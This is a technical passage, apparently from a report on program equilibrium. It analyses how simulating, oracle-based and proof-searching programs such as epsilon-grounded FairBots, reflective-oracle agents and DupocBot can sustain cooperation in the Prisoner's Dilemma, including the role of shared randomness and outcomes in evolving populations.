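Without a shared list, a pirate can profit when the other two don't both hire lawyers. The first pirate's program can base its decision on a number so far down the list that it stays the same in all the rounds that another program simulates. The program defects if this number is below 0.75. Each of the other pirates then sees defection in at most 75% of games, independently of what the other sees and of the first pirate's real move. They both hire lawyers in at most 56% of games, so the first pirate averages at least 10.75 pieces. If they respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still averages at least 10.66.

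This shows only that the uncorrelated bot fails. Other simulating programs sometimes do better. For example, in the earlier game where one player sends money and the other returns part of it, a program that tests the other player twice can sustain honest trade, while uncorrelated bots can't.

### A limit for every simulating program

Cooper and colleagues then prove that no simulating programs can keep the pirates cooperating without shared randomness. The result covers all "simulationist" programs that finish with probability 1 and don't hang as a punishment.

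The depth of a run is the length of the longest chain of simulations below it. A program that simulates nothing has depth 0. Any simulation must have a smaller depth than the run that started it. So if a deviator defects only at depth 5 or more, another program can detect this only if its own depth is at least 6. The real programs use different random numbers, so their depths are independent.

Suppose 5 is the greatest depth that the first pirate's program reaches in at least 75% of games, and the first pirate defects whenever its program reaches that depth. It gains 4 pieces when it defects and escapes punishment, and loses 1 whenever the others both hire lawyers. Defecting is unprofitable only if the others both hire lawyers in at least 75% of games, so the second pirate's program must reach depth 6 at least that often.

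The second pirate could then defect at depth 6 or more. By the same reasoning, the first pirate's program would have to reach depth 7 in at least 75% of games, which contradicts 5 being the greatest depth it reaches that often. Avoiding this contradiction would require both programs to run forever in most games.

It is not known exactly which equilibria simulating programs can sustain without shared randomness, even with only two players.

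### What changes in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma

With the payoffs used in this report, mutual cooperation doesn't require simulating several rounds or controlling the random numbers, because the ε-grounded FairBot achieves it with one simulation and fresh random numbers. A correlated grim-trigger bot has the same upper limit on ε as the FairBot and loses the same ε points against always-defect.

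The argument about depth shows why this game is so undemanding. Each defection needs only a third of a defection in response, so the share of runs still going can fall by up to two-thirds from one depth to the next, which allows the simulations to end. The FairBot's chains shrink at exactly this rate when ε is at its upper limit of 2/3.

Simulating several rounds allows agreements that one simulation can't enforce. Suppose the players agree that the first will always cooperate and the second will cooperate about two-thirds of the time. If the first player's program sees only one move, it has to cooperate whichever move it sees, so the second player could defect every time. Uncorrelated bots can follow a schedule in which the second player defects every third round, and punish any unscheduled defection. With ε = 0.1, the first player averages about 2.1 points and the second about 3.3. The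 payoffs are additively separable, so the bots don't need a shared list.

The shared list matters if defecting against a cooperator scores 7 instead of 4. The previous section showed that a broad class of programs using fresh random numbers can't sustain cooperation in that game. The depth argument extends this result to all the simulating programs covered by the theorem, provided they have no shared randomness.

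If one player defects in a share p of games, the other must now respond in at least 4p/(3 + 3p) of all games. If the first player defects in every game, the second player's program must detect this, and so reach depth 1, in at least 67% of games. The second player could defect in just those games, so the first player's program must reach depth 2 in at least 53% of games. For depths 3 and 4, the figures are 46% and 42%. They keep falling but never go below a third, so each program would have to run forever in at least a third of games.

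With a shared list, both programs are always in the same round. A deviator can gain 4 points by exploiting a grim-trigger bot, but only if the real round is the one where the deviator starts defecting. If the real round comes later, it loses 2. Two grim-trigger bots are therefore a program equilibrium if ε is at most 1/3, and each scores 3. If ε is small, correlated bots can also take turns exploiting each other in equilibrium, for about 3.5 points each.

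For ordinary payoffs, the simpler program has the advantage of being easier to combine with others. Suppose a correlated bot meets an ε-grounded FairBot that still draws fresh random numbers for each simulation. Both use ε = 0.1. The correlated bot simulates the FairBot in every earlier round. In all but the first of those rounds, the FairBot starts a new simulation of the correlated bot with a new list of random numbers, which has several earlier rounds of its own. Each run of the correlated bot leads to 8.1 new runs on average, so the tree of simulations usually grows without end. Even if the simulator stores and reuses results, the correlated bot finishes only about 21% of the time.

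## A simulator that answers even when the recursion has no end

Two plain copiers never finish because each waits for the other's simulated move. A more powerful simulator might return an answer for every pair of programs, even a pair that would run forever. Slepnev raised a version of this idea in the comments on the 2009 post, asking whether one could add "magical predictor oracles" to the readable-code game without creating a contradiction.

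The simulator's answers can contradict what the programs do, because the programs act on those answers. If the simulator predicts that a program will cooperate, the program may defect because of that prediction. The answers therefore have to be consistent with what the programs do after receiving them. Simulation then means solving a set of equations rather than running a process that has to finish.

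### Three pairs of programs

Suppose program A cooperates with probability p and program B with probability q. Each call to the simulator returns a single move, so simulate(B, A) returns "cooperate" with probability q. The simulator's answers are consistent if A and B, when they receive those answers, cooperate with probabilities p and q.

If A and B are both plain copiers, the equations are p = q and q = p, so every probability from 0 to 1 is a solution. If the simulator always returns "cooperate", both programs cooperate and score 3, and if it always returns "defect", both defect and score 1. If it returns "cooperate" 40% of the time, each averages 1.8. Each copier now finishes because its one call to the simulator returns an answer, but nothing in the copiers' code selects cooperation.

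Now let B do the opposite of what its opponent does in simulation, while A is still a copier. The equations are

p = q and q = 1 − p.

No deterministic answer is consistent. If A cooperates, B defects, but then A should have copied the defection. If A defects, B cooperates, but then A should have cooperated. The only solution is for both to cooperate half the time, which gives each an average of 2 points.

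Finally, let A and B be ε-grounded FairBots with the same ε. They are copies, so they share a single probability:

q = ε + (1 − ε)q.

This simplifies to εq = ε, so q = 1 for any ε above 0. Even a one-in-a-million chance of cooperating without simulating makes full cooperation the only solution. If the programs defected instead of cooperating when they skipped the simulation, the equation would be q = (1 − ε)q, and the only solution would be q = 0.

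Letting the simulator answer at random ensures that a consistent solution exists even when any fixed answer would be wrong, and a random branch in the programs leaves only one solution when there would otherwise be many.

### Comparison with ordinary simulation

If ordinary simulation finishes with probability 1, its result is the only consistent answer. Given any consistent set of answers, we can replace each one with a real run of the program, which gets its own answers from the simulator. Because the answers were consistent, this doesn't change any probabilities. After n rounds of replacement, the simulator's answers matter only if the tree of runs is more than n levels deep. The chance of that shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the answers match those from ordinary simulation.

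For two ε-grounded FairBots, the new simulator therefore changes only the running time. With ε = 0.1, a game takes at most two calls, instead of 18 simulations on average.

If the tree might not end, there may be several consistent answers. The strict sampler from an earlier section cooperates at once with probability 0.4, and otherwise runs its opponent twice and cooperates only if it sees cooperation both times. For two copies, a consistent q must satisfy

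q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The program's chance of finishing satisfies the same equation, whose solutions are 1 and 2/3. With the new simulator, both programs always finish. Depending on the simulator's answers, they either always cooperate and score 3, or cooperate two-thirds of the time and average 2.33.

The new simulator also makes cooperation possible when defecting against a cooperator scores 7 instead of 4, where programs using fresh random numbers could not both deter defection and finish. Suppose a strict sampler takes two samples and has ε = 0.2. It cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.8p² against an opponent that cooperates with probability p. That opponent can average at most 3 points, by always cooperating. Two copies of the sampler now finish, but they have two consistent probabilities of cooperating, 1 and 0.25. They are a program equilibrium if the simulator settles on 1, but if it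 settles on 0.25, each averages only about 2.06 points.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) showed in *Reflective Oracles* that a device of this kind can exist mathematically for all programs at once. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs may be unable to answer. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that have access to the same oracle. The best-known oracle, which tells a program whether another program will ever halt, would not be enough here because it makes it possible to predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use the oracle themselves.

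Each question names a program M, which returns 0 or 1, and a fraction p. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the two are equal, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Each call is independent of the others, even if the question is the same.

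In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 can stand for cooperation, and M can be the opponent's program playing against one's own. Opaque programs could use such an oracle because they need only the two handles to query it. A program could find its opponent's probability of cooperating to any desired precision by trying different fractions. To get a single simulated move, it could draw a random number between 0 and 1 and use the oracle to check whether the opponent's probability of cooperating is greater than that number. If the opponent cooperates 70% of the time, the answer will be yes 70% of the time.

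Fallenstein and colleagues illustrate the third rule with a version of the liar paradox. A program asks the oracle whether it will return 1 with probability greater than one half, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would always say yes and the program would always return 0. If it were below one half, the oracle would always say no and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly one half, which allows the oracle to answer at random, and to be consistent it must say yes half the time.

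### Why a consistent oracle exists

The liar program also shows why the oracle has to be able to randomise. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, and m the probability that the program returns 1. The program does the opposite of the answer, so m = 1 − x, which is a straight line on a graph. The oracle's rules require x to be 0 when m is below one half and 1 when m is above it. If the oracle couldn't randomise, its graph would jump from 0 to 1, and the program's line would pass through the gap. Allowing any value of x when m is exactly one half fills the gap, and the two graphs meet where x and m are both one half.

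Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same idea to every possible question at once. A complete guess about the oracle and the programs consists of a probability of "yes" for each question and a probability of returning 1 for each program. The oracle's rules and the programs' code determine which revisions of it are allowed. A guess is consistent if it is one of its own allowed revisions.

Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a guess exists under certain conditions. Every guess must have at least one allowed revision, and any mixture of two allowed revisions of the same guess must also be allowed. If a sequence of guesses and a sequence of their allowed revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions must be allowed for the limit of the guesses. The rule for ties ensures that the oracle meets these conditions. There are infinitely many programs, so the proof uses an infinite-dimensional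 version of the theorem.

The proof doesn't provide a practical way to build the oracle. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that some reflective oracles are "limit computable". This means a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's probabilities, but there may be no way to calculate how close each estimate is.

Players would also have to use the same oracle, since different reflective oracles can give different answers. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this assumption as critical and hard to justify. The assumption is less of a problem in Slepnev's tournament, where the organisers provide one simulator for everyone.

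A reflective oracle can answer questions about programs that don't halt. By Kusum's definition, it assigns such a program a probability of returning 1 that lies between the chance that it really returns 1 and the chance that it doesn't return 0. One program from an earlier section cooperates half the time, and otherwise simulates its opponent until it sees cooperation. Against always-defect, this program never returns "defect", so the oracle may give it any probability of cooperating from 0.5 to 1. The real program still runs forever half the time, because it keeps simulating always-defect and never sees cooperation.

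### Choosing among the consistent answers

Whether two plain copiers cooperate depends on which reflective oracle they use. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant 2017) describes joint work on an oracle for programs that each come with a statement of their player's payoffs. When several answers are consistent, the oracle chooses one where no player could do better under another consistent answer without some other player doing worse. For two copiers, it would choose mutual cooperation.

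The oracle also needs a rule about whose payoffs count. For every possible program, there is another with exactly opposite payoffs, so any change that helped one would harm the other. Garrabrant therefore counts only the programs involved in the computation. An uninvolved program that benefits when both copiers defect then has no influence on the result. The post outlines this approach without proofs and says that deciding which computations depend on each other is hard.

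With such an oracle, the plain copier would score 3 against its copy and 1 against always-defect, so unlike the ε-grounded FairBot, it could cooperate with itself without losing ε points to defectors. Two copiers would also be a program equilibrium, since the best reply to a copier is to cooperate.

But copiers do badly against an opponent that is slightly less cooperative than they are. Suppose the opponent finds the copier's probability of cooperating and cooperates with a probability one percentage point lower, or never if that would be below 0. Because the copier matches the opponent's probability, the only consistent outcome is for both to defect every time. Against the same opponent, an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.1 cooperates 91% of the time and the opponent 90%, and both average about 2.8 points.

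### Why payoff-maximising agents still defect

Copiers follow a fixed rule, but Fallenstein and colleagues were mainly interested in agents that use the oracle to find the move with the highest expected payoff. Such an agent compares its moves while treating the opponent's behaviour as unaffected by its own choice. This is called causal decision theory because it compares only the effects that each move would cause.

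The agent can't make this comparison simply by running the opponent, since the opponent may be running it in turn. It uses a helper program, E, and payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1. E runs the opponent to get a move, then calculates the payoff u₁ from cooperating with it and the payoff u₀ from defecting. It returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2.

E returns 1 with probability above one half if cooperating is better, and below one half if defecting is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and cooperates if the answer is yes. It calls the oracle only once, so two such agents always finish.

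Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that any Nash equilibrium of the game can result from some reflective oracle. If the equilibrium requires random moves, the randomness comes from the oracle's answers to tied questions.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always scores 1 point less than defecting, so there are no ties. Dividing this difference by the highest payoff, 4, gives −1/4, so E returns 1 with probability (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8. Because this is less than one half, every reflective oracle must answer no, and the agent defects. Two such agents score 1 each. A cooperative oracle wouldn't help, because there is only one consistent answer.

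The agent also defects against an ε-grounded FairBot, just as always-defect would, although it would score more by cooperating. It defects because it treats the FairBot's move as fixed, when the FairBot usually copies a prediction of the agent's own move. Removing the endless recursion is therefore not enough to produce cooperation.

An author choosing which program to submit can do better than the agent, because the oracle's predictions depend on the program submitted. Submitting always-cooperate instead of the agent would change the prediction the FairBot receives.

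### Agents that treat their own choice as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles, and an alternative it introduces, to study agents that predict their own behaviour as well as everyone else's. Such an agent can treat its own move as evidence about an opponent that may be running the same program. It chooses the move with the highest expected payoff once that evidence is counted, an approach called evidential decision theory.

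In one example from Meulemans and colleagues, the agent believes with probability α that its opponent is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes that the opponent was chosen independently and cooperates with some probability x. The agent therefore expects the opponent to cooperate with probability α + (1 − α)x if it cooperates itself, and with probability (1 − α)x if it defects. The difference is α, so cooperating gives up 1 point and brings an expected 3α. With this report's payoffs, the agent cooperates in a single round if α is above 1/3. The threshold is 1/2 in the paper's own payoff table, which has a smaller reward for mutual cooperation.

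They also consider agents that play repeatedly but care only about the current round. Two copies always make the same move, and each time their moves match, they have more evidence that they are copies. The copies may therefore defect for several rounds and then cooperate from then on. With the payoffs used here and a starting α of 0.1, they switch once an independently chosen opponent would have had less than about a 22% chance of defecting in every round so far. If α starts too low, they may never switch.

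If the agent's beliefs about itself and its opponent are independent, Meulemans and colleagues find that long-run play again approaches a Nash equilibrium, which in this game means defection. The cooperation therefore comes from the agents' belief that they are similar and from their treating their choices as evidence. The oracle only lets them predict one another consistently.

Two agents that cooperate for this reason in a single round are not a program equilibrium. Suppose both start with α = 0.5, so both cooperate and score 3. If one author submits always-defect instead, the other agent has no earlier rounds to learn from and still cooperates, so always-defect scores 4. Meulemans and colleagues use a different definition of equilibrium, in which an agent considering defection may expect its counterpart to defect too. That expectation may be reasonable if the agent thinks it is facing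 a copy, but it doesn't stop the other author from submitting a different program.

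## Scores against particular opponents and in mixed populations

A program equilibrium shows which program to submit if the other player submits the matching one. Authors often won't know which program they will face, so they also need to know how their own scores against other opponents. With Slepnev's ordinary simulator, the payoff formula gives these scores for the ε-grounded FairBot and always-defect.

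| Opponent | Score of the ε-grounded FairBot | Score of always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Always-defect** | 1 − ε | 1 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 3 | 4 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 3 | 1 + 3ε |

The FairBot loses ε points against always-defect because it sometimes cooperates without simulating and gets nothing in return. With ε = 0.01, it scores 0.99 and the defector scores 1.03. It also scores one point less against always-cooperate than always-defect would. But against another FairBot it scores 3, where always-defect would score 1.03. That gain is almost 200 times the loss to a defector, so even a small chance of meeting another FairBot can justify submitting one.

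### Why no program dominates always-defect

No program weakly dominates always-defect, so an author has to weigh these chances.

Suppose first that M defects against everyone. The simulator returns only moves, so no opaque opponent can tell M apart from always-defect. M therefore gets the same score as always-defect in every game.

Now suppose that M cooperates with some program X with a probability c above 0. Its author may then meet an opponent that punishes exactly this:

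```
if simulate(opponent, X) = Cooperate:
    return Defect
otherwise:
    return Cooperate
```

Always-defect never cooperates with X, so this punisher always cooperates with always-defect, which scores 4. The punisher cooperates with M only 1 − c of the time, so M scores at most 4 − 3c, less than always-defect. Running forever against X wouldn't help M, because the punisher would then hang too, and a program that hangs counts as defecting.

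If X is always-cooperate and ε is 0.1, the ε-grounded FairBot scores 0.9 against the punisher.

The same reasoning applies to any two programs that behave differently. Say M cooperates with X 60% of the time and N 50% of the time. An opponent can run whichever program it faces against X 1,000 times, and cooperate if that program cooperates in more than 55% of the runs. It will misjudge M or N less than once in 1,000 games, so M scores at least 2.99 and N at most 1.01. N would score higher than M against an opponent with the opposite rule, so neither program dominates the other. Likewise, always-defect doesn't dominate any program that behaves differently from it.

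*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar obstacle for programs that read code. An opponent that reads code can reward or punish any feature of it, for instance by cooperating with every program except one. The paper also studies "modal agents", which base their moves only on what they can prove about how their opponents behave. If two modal agents behave differently, there is always a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent would cooperate with always-defect.

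Another of their examples, JustBot, cooperates with any program that cooperates with one particular FairBot. A program could exploit JustBot by cooperating with that FairBot and with nothing else. But JustBot and the FairBot behave identically, so no modal agent can treat them differently.

Simulating programs can distinguish an ε-grounded FairBot from an imitation because of FairBot's random branch. Suppose the imitation copies the move its opponent makes against FairBot. It always defects against always-defect, whereas the real FairBot occasionally cooperates. A deviator can simulate its opponent against always-defect 100 times, cooperate if any run produces cooperation, and otherwise defect. It then cooperates with the real FairBot and scores almost exactly 4 against the imitation.

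Barasz and colleagues do not expect programs like TrollBot and JustBot to arise naturally. That is a fair reason to care less about dominance, since nobody gains much by submitting a punisher. But always-defect is an obvious program to submit, so a program that lost nothing to it would be a real improvement.

### A FairBot that loses nothing to always-defect

The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates blindly only because something has to end the chain of simulations. A probe can do this instead:

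```
with probability ε:
    return simulate(opponent, always-cooperate)
otherwise:
    return simulate(opponent, self)
```

We call this program the probe-grounded FairBot. Always-defect defects in both simulations, so the program always defects too. Both score 1, which eliminates the loss of ε points.

Two copies still finish. The chain continues with probability 1 − ε at each step until one program runs the other against always-cooperate. Whichever branch the tested program takes, it runs always-cooperate, which cooperates without simulating anything. The tested program copies this move, and so does every program above it, so both players score 3. Each real program needs two more simulations on average than an ε-grounded FairBot would, or 11 instead of 9 when ε is 0.1.

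To check that this is a program equilibrium, suppose a deviator cooperates with the probe-grounded FairBot with probability p, and with always-cooperate with probability r. The bot cooperates with probability εr + (1 − ε)p, so the deviator's expected payoff is

1 + 3εr + p(2 − 3ε).

The deviator does best to set r to 1. Its payoff is then what it would get against an ε-grounded FairBot, so cooperation is again a best reply when ε is at most 2/3.

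Willis found in *A failed solution to open-source game theory* that a probe used alone is easy to exploit, and the probe-grounded FairBot still has some of this weakness. E2, which copies the move its opponent makes against always-defect, cooperates with always-cooperate but defects against the probe-grounded FairBot. E2 scores 1 + 3ε and the bot scores 1 − ε, the same as when always-defect meets an ε-grounded FairBot.

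No opponent can do more damage than this, because the bot's expected payoff is 1 − εr + (2 + ε)p, which is never below 1 − ε. Opponents also have little reason to try. With ε = 0.1, E2 scores 1.3 but would have scored 3 by cooperating.

A deeper test only changes which program can exploit the bot. If the bot tests its opponent against P1 instead of always-cooperate, E2 fails the test and both score 1. But E3 cooperates with P1 and defects against the bot, so it gets the same 1 + 3ε.

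### Programs that search for proofs

Some programs read their opponent's code and look for proofs about what it will do. Slepnev's rules for opaque programs exclude them, but an ε-grounded FairBot could meet them in a tournament with readable code.

The basic example is DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft that two copies cooperate with each other. Barasz and colleagues published the proof, calling the program FairBot.

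The result is surprising because each program seems to need a proof that the other will cooperate before it can cooperate. The result follows from Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems strong enough to express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if statement S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld used the theorem to show that DupocBot also cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot.

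1. If S is provable, DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If DupocBot cooperates, so does the FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. Both earlier steps follow directly from the programs' code, so the formal system can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable. DupocBot finds the proof, and both programs cooperate.

The FairBot's random numbers add little difficulty to the proof, because Oesterheld treats them as an endless string of bits that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. The proof then needs only two cases, strings that begin with three zeros and strings that don't. It doesn't need to show that two FairBots finish with probability 1, which would be harder.

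A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Oesterheld notes that the result for two DupocBots still holds if each checks only proofs up to some large length, such as a million characters.

As with grounding, the outcome depends on which move the program looks for. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect against it. The argument from Löb's theorem still works with the two moves swapped, so two CupodBots defect against each other.

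Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and scores 4, while CupodBot cooperates and scores 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code turns each program into the other, and turns any proof about them into a proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot cooperates only after proving that its opponent will, so it can't be the only one to cooperate. The scores were much closer between the corresponding simulators, one grounded in cooperation and the other in defection.

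PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds the proof that DupocBot requires and also proves that its opponent would defect against always-defect with probability at least θ. It therefore defects against the ε-grounded FairBot if θ is above 1 − ε, scoring 1 + 3ε while the FairBot scores 1 − ε. The original version by Barasz and colleagues requires certainty (θ = 1), so it defects against every ε-grounded FairBot.

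The probe-grounded FairBot always defects against always-defect, so it meets this requirement for any θ, but it fails the other one. PrudentBot defects against always-cooperate, and the probe-grounded FairBot copies that defection with probability ε. PrudentBot therefore can't prove that the probe-grounded FairBot will cooperate, so both programs defect and score 1. The probe-grounded FairBot doesn't have this problem with DupocBot, which cooperates with always-cooperate.

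Oesterheld's note concludes that if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε, then DupocBot, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot all cooperate with one another, and any two of them form a program equilibrium. Programmers who want cooperation can therefore use quite different methods without agreeing on one beforehand, as long as their programs are equally willing to cooperate with always-cooperate or, like PrudentBot, don't punish programs that do. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the three.

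### Whether to exploit always-cooperate

Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to defect against always-cooperate because they consider it a serious fault to miss the extra point. Almost anything can be described as a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and people happily exploit most of the things that "cooperate" regardless. Barasz and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus counts as an always-cooperator because it could mutate and make this person much sicker but almost certainly won't, yet nobody would spread it in return.

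In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld was less sure that cooperating with always-cooperate is a fault. A program can safely defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, but someone who knows the research might submit always-cooperate as part of a plan, such as the earlier scheme of drawing a program at random from P0, P1, P2 and so on.

A simulating program can copy PrudentBot's approach by first running its opponent against always-defect. The obvious version defects if the opponent cooperates in this test, and otherwise acts as an ε-grounded FairBot. It defects against always-cooperate, as intended, but it also often defects against its own copy. The copy's random branch makes it cooperate with always-defect with probability ε, so it fails the test that often. At each level of simulation, the program is at least as likely to defect because of a failed test as to end the chain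 by cooperating at random. With ε = 0.1, two copies cooperate only 47% of the time.

Repeating the test fixes this:

```
if 10 runs of simulate(opponent, always-defect) all return Cooperate:
    return Defect
with probability ε:
    return Cooperate
otherwise:
    return simulate(opponent, self)
```

Always-cooperate cooperates in all ten runs and loses 4 to 0. With ε = 0.1, a copy of this "prudent FairBot" cooperates in all ten only once in 10 billion games. Allowing for errors further down the chain of simulations, each program defects about once in a billion games. Two copies are not quite a program equilibrium, because a deviator that never cooperated with always-defect would avoid those errors and gain a little, though only about two billionths of a point.

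The program still loses ε points to always-defect, and it now also does badly against opponents whose moves depend on how it plays against always-cooperate. The table gives its scores with ε = 0.1.

| Opponent | Score of the ε-grounded FairBot | Score of the prudent FairBot |
|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate (P0)** | 3 | 4 |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | 3 | 3 |
| **Probe-grounded FairBot** | 3 | 1.89 |
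| **P1** | 3 | 0.9 |

Suppose the opponent's author draws P0 half the time, P1 a quarter of the time, and so on. The prudent FairBot averages about 2.55 points against this mixture, while the ε-grounded FairBot gets 3. If some opponents are always-cooperate by accident and the rest come from the mixture, exploiting always-cooperate raises the average score only if the accidental ones make up more than about 31% of all opponents.

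Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of entries in a real tournament would be fundamentally broken, while hardly anyone would submit the random scheme. He thought programs that cooperate regardless might well be common enough that an entrant who wants to win should mostly exploit them. But not every broken program always cooperates, so this guess doesn't settle how common such programs would be.

The best policy would depend on why the opponent cooperates. Oesterheld imagined a tournament in which each program receives the name of its opponent's author. A program could then be careful with an expert's entry and exploit a beginner's. Filan considered a program that checks whether its opponent was designed with strategy in mind, and acts as either a FairBot or always-defect depending on the result. But two authors might write this check differently, and one might get it wrong. The check also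 makes the program longer, and so harder for proof-searching opponents to analyse.

A program's author mainly wants to know whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. In a repeated game, a player can test this by defecting once, say in round 20, and watching what happens, but a program that plays only one round can't.

An opponent might cooperate with always-defect but defect against any other program that defects against it, so the test against always-defect doesn't show how the opponent would respond to a different defector. Filan therefore suggested a program that looks for a proof that "if I defect, my opponent will cooperate", and defects if it finds one. This program would exploit always-cooperate. It shouldn't find such a proof about its own copy, because the copy makes the same move.

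The copy is hard to predict because its behaviour depends on a proof search that fails. To predict it, the program has to prove that the search will fail. That would also prove that the formal system being searched is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. But by a theorem of Gödel's, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. PrudentBot has the same problem when it tries to prove that DupocBot defects against always-defect. Barasz and colleagues solved it by letting PrudentBot do that one proof in a stronger system, which adds the assumption that the weaker system is consistent.

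Simulators avoid these logical problems, but Filan didn't see how a simulator would specify "a version of me that defects". It could run the opponent and change the memory where the opponent stores its prediction, which Filan called very hacky. Oesterheld suggested that the question is easier to define if programs can only run each other, because one could replace every call to one's own program with a fixed move. Slepnev's simulator can't alter a running program in this way, so always-defect is the closest available substitute for a version of itself that defects.

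Some outside test program seems necessary. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that doesn't use other test programs can't provably cooperate with DupocBot and also defect against always-cooperate. The decision graphs from an earlier section also can't defect against always-cooperate if they simulate only the current game and always cooperate with their copies, because they then defect only after seeing a defection.

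### When simulators outscore defectors

The value of each program depends on how common the others are. Suppose programs meet at random in a large population, where a share x are ε-grounded FairBots and the rest are always-defect. Their average scores are:

- FairBot: 3x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)
- Always-defect: (1 + 3ε)x + (1 − x)

The FairBots do better if x is greater than ε/(2 − 2ε). With ε = 0.01, this threshold is about 0.5%, and with ε = 0.1 it is about 5.6%. At ε = 2/3, the largest value that still gives an equilibrium, it reaches 100%.

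Below the threshold, FairBots play each other too rarely to recover what they lose to defectors. A few of them can still succeed if they are paired with each other more often than under random matching. With ε = 0.01, they need only about 0.5% of their games to be against each other, however rare they are in the population.

The probe-grounded FairBot can outscore defectors without this help. It gets 3 against its own kind and 1 against defectors, so it averages 1 + 2x when its share of the population is x. Defectors always average 1, so any positive share is enough, as it was for exact-copy programs.

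Always-cooperate programs make things harder for both kinds of FairBot, because defectors get 4 from each of them. If they make up a share y of the population, the ε-grounded FairBot outscores always-defect only if

x > y/2 + ε/(2 − 2ε).

The corresponding condition for the probe-grounded FairBot is x > y/2. If 20% of the population always cooperates, even probe-grounded FairBots must make up more than 10% of it to outscore the defectors.

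These formulas also apply to an author choosing between the two programs for a single game. The shares are then the author's probabilities of meeting each type of opponent.

In an evolving population, the help that defectors get from always-cooperate is temporary. Suppose a program's share grows whenever its score is above the population average, a model called replicator dynamics. Let z be the share of defectors. The ε-grounded FairBot's score minus the average is

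z[(2 − 2ε)x − ε].

The share of always-cooperate programs cancels out of the difference between the FairBots' score and the population average, because these programs raise the defectors' scores but lose enough to defectors to offset the effect on the average. As long as any defectors remain, FairBots gain share if they start above the original threshold and lose it if they start below. For probe-grounded FairBots the difference is 2xz, so their share never falls.

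Suppose a population starts with 90% always-cooperate, 5% always-defect and 5% ε-grounded FairBots. With ε = 0.01, the defectors first grow to about 90% by exploiting the cooperators, while the FairBots slowly increase to about 9%. The defectors then decline because few cooperators are left to exploit, and the FairBots end up with 99.9% of the population. With ε = 0.1, the same starting population ends with only defectors, because the FairBots' initial 5% share is just below the threshold.

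If every combination of starting shares for the three programs is equally likely, the FairBots start above the threshold with probability (1 − threshold)².

| ε | Smallest share from which FairBots grow | Random starting populations that end in full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 0.5% | 99% |
| **0.1** | 5.6% | 89% |
| **1/3** | 25% | 56% |
| **1/2** | 50% | 25% |

Probe-grounded FairBots reach full cooperation from every random start.

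Duclaux and colleagues ran a similar experiment with eight programs that read code and never move at random, including always-cooperate, always-defect, DupocBot, CupodBot and P1, which they call TitForTatBot. Each payoff was 1 point lower than the one used here, which doesn't affect the comparison. The outcomes of two pairings depend on an open question about the length of proofs. When they assumed one answer, every population they simulated from a random start reached full cooperation, and when they assumed the opposite answer, 95.9% did.

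In most runs, DupocBot survived alongside always-cooperate and P1, since all three cooperate with one another and score the same. But always-defect can invade a population of always-cooperate programs, and OBot can invade a population of P1 because, like E2, it cooperates with always-cooperate and defects against P1. In a population of DupocBots, none of the eight programs scores higher than DupocBot.

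The dynamics didn't lead to defection, but defection remained a possible equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues also found equilibria in which players choose among the programs at random. In one of them, both sides cooperate in 11 out of 18 games and average the equivalent of 2.5 points under the payoffs used here. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least a ninth of the time.

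Populations of simulators can become less secure in the same way. Once the defectors are gone, the ε-grounded FairBot and always-cooperate score the same, so either may spread by chance. If FairBots fall below about a third of the population, a few newly arrived defectors will outscore them. With ε = 0.01, the FairBots will still eventually outcompete the defectors unless their share has drifted below 0.5%.

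The prudent FairBot can prevent this drift. In a population of ε-grounded FairBots and always-cooperate programs, it averages 3 + y points while the others get at most 3, so it spreads and drives out always-cooperate. Among probe-grounded FairBots, it wouldn't spread unless always-cooperate was common, because they defect against it in response to its defection against always-cooperate.

Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot loses 0.03 points per game for running simulations. Always-cooperate then scores slightly more against it than a second FairBot would, so two FairBots are no longer an equilibrium. Always-cooperate can spread through a population of FairBots, and defectors can then spread too.

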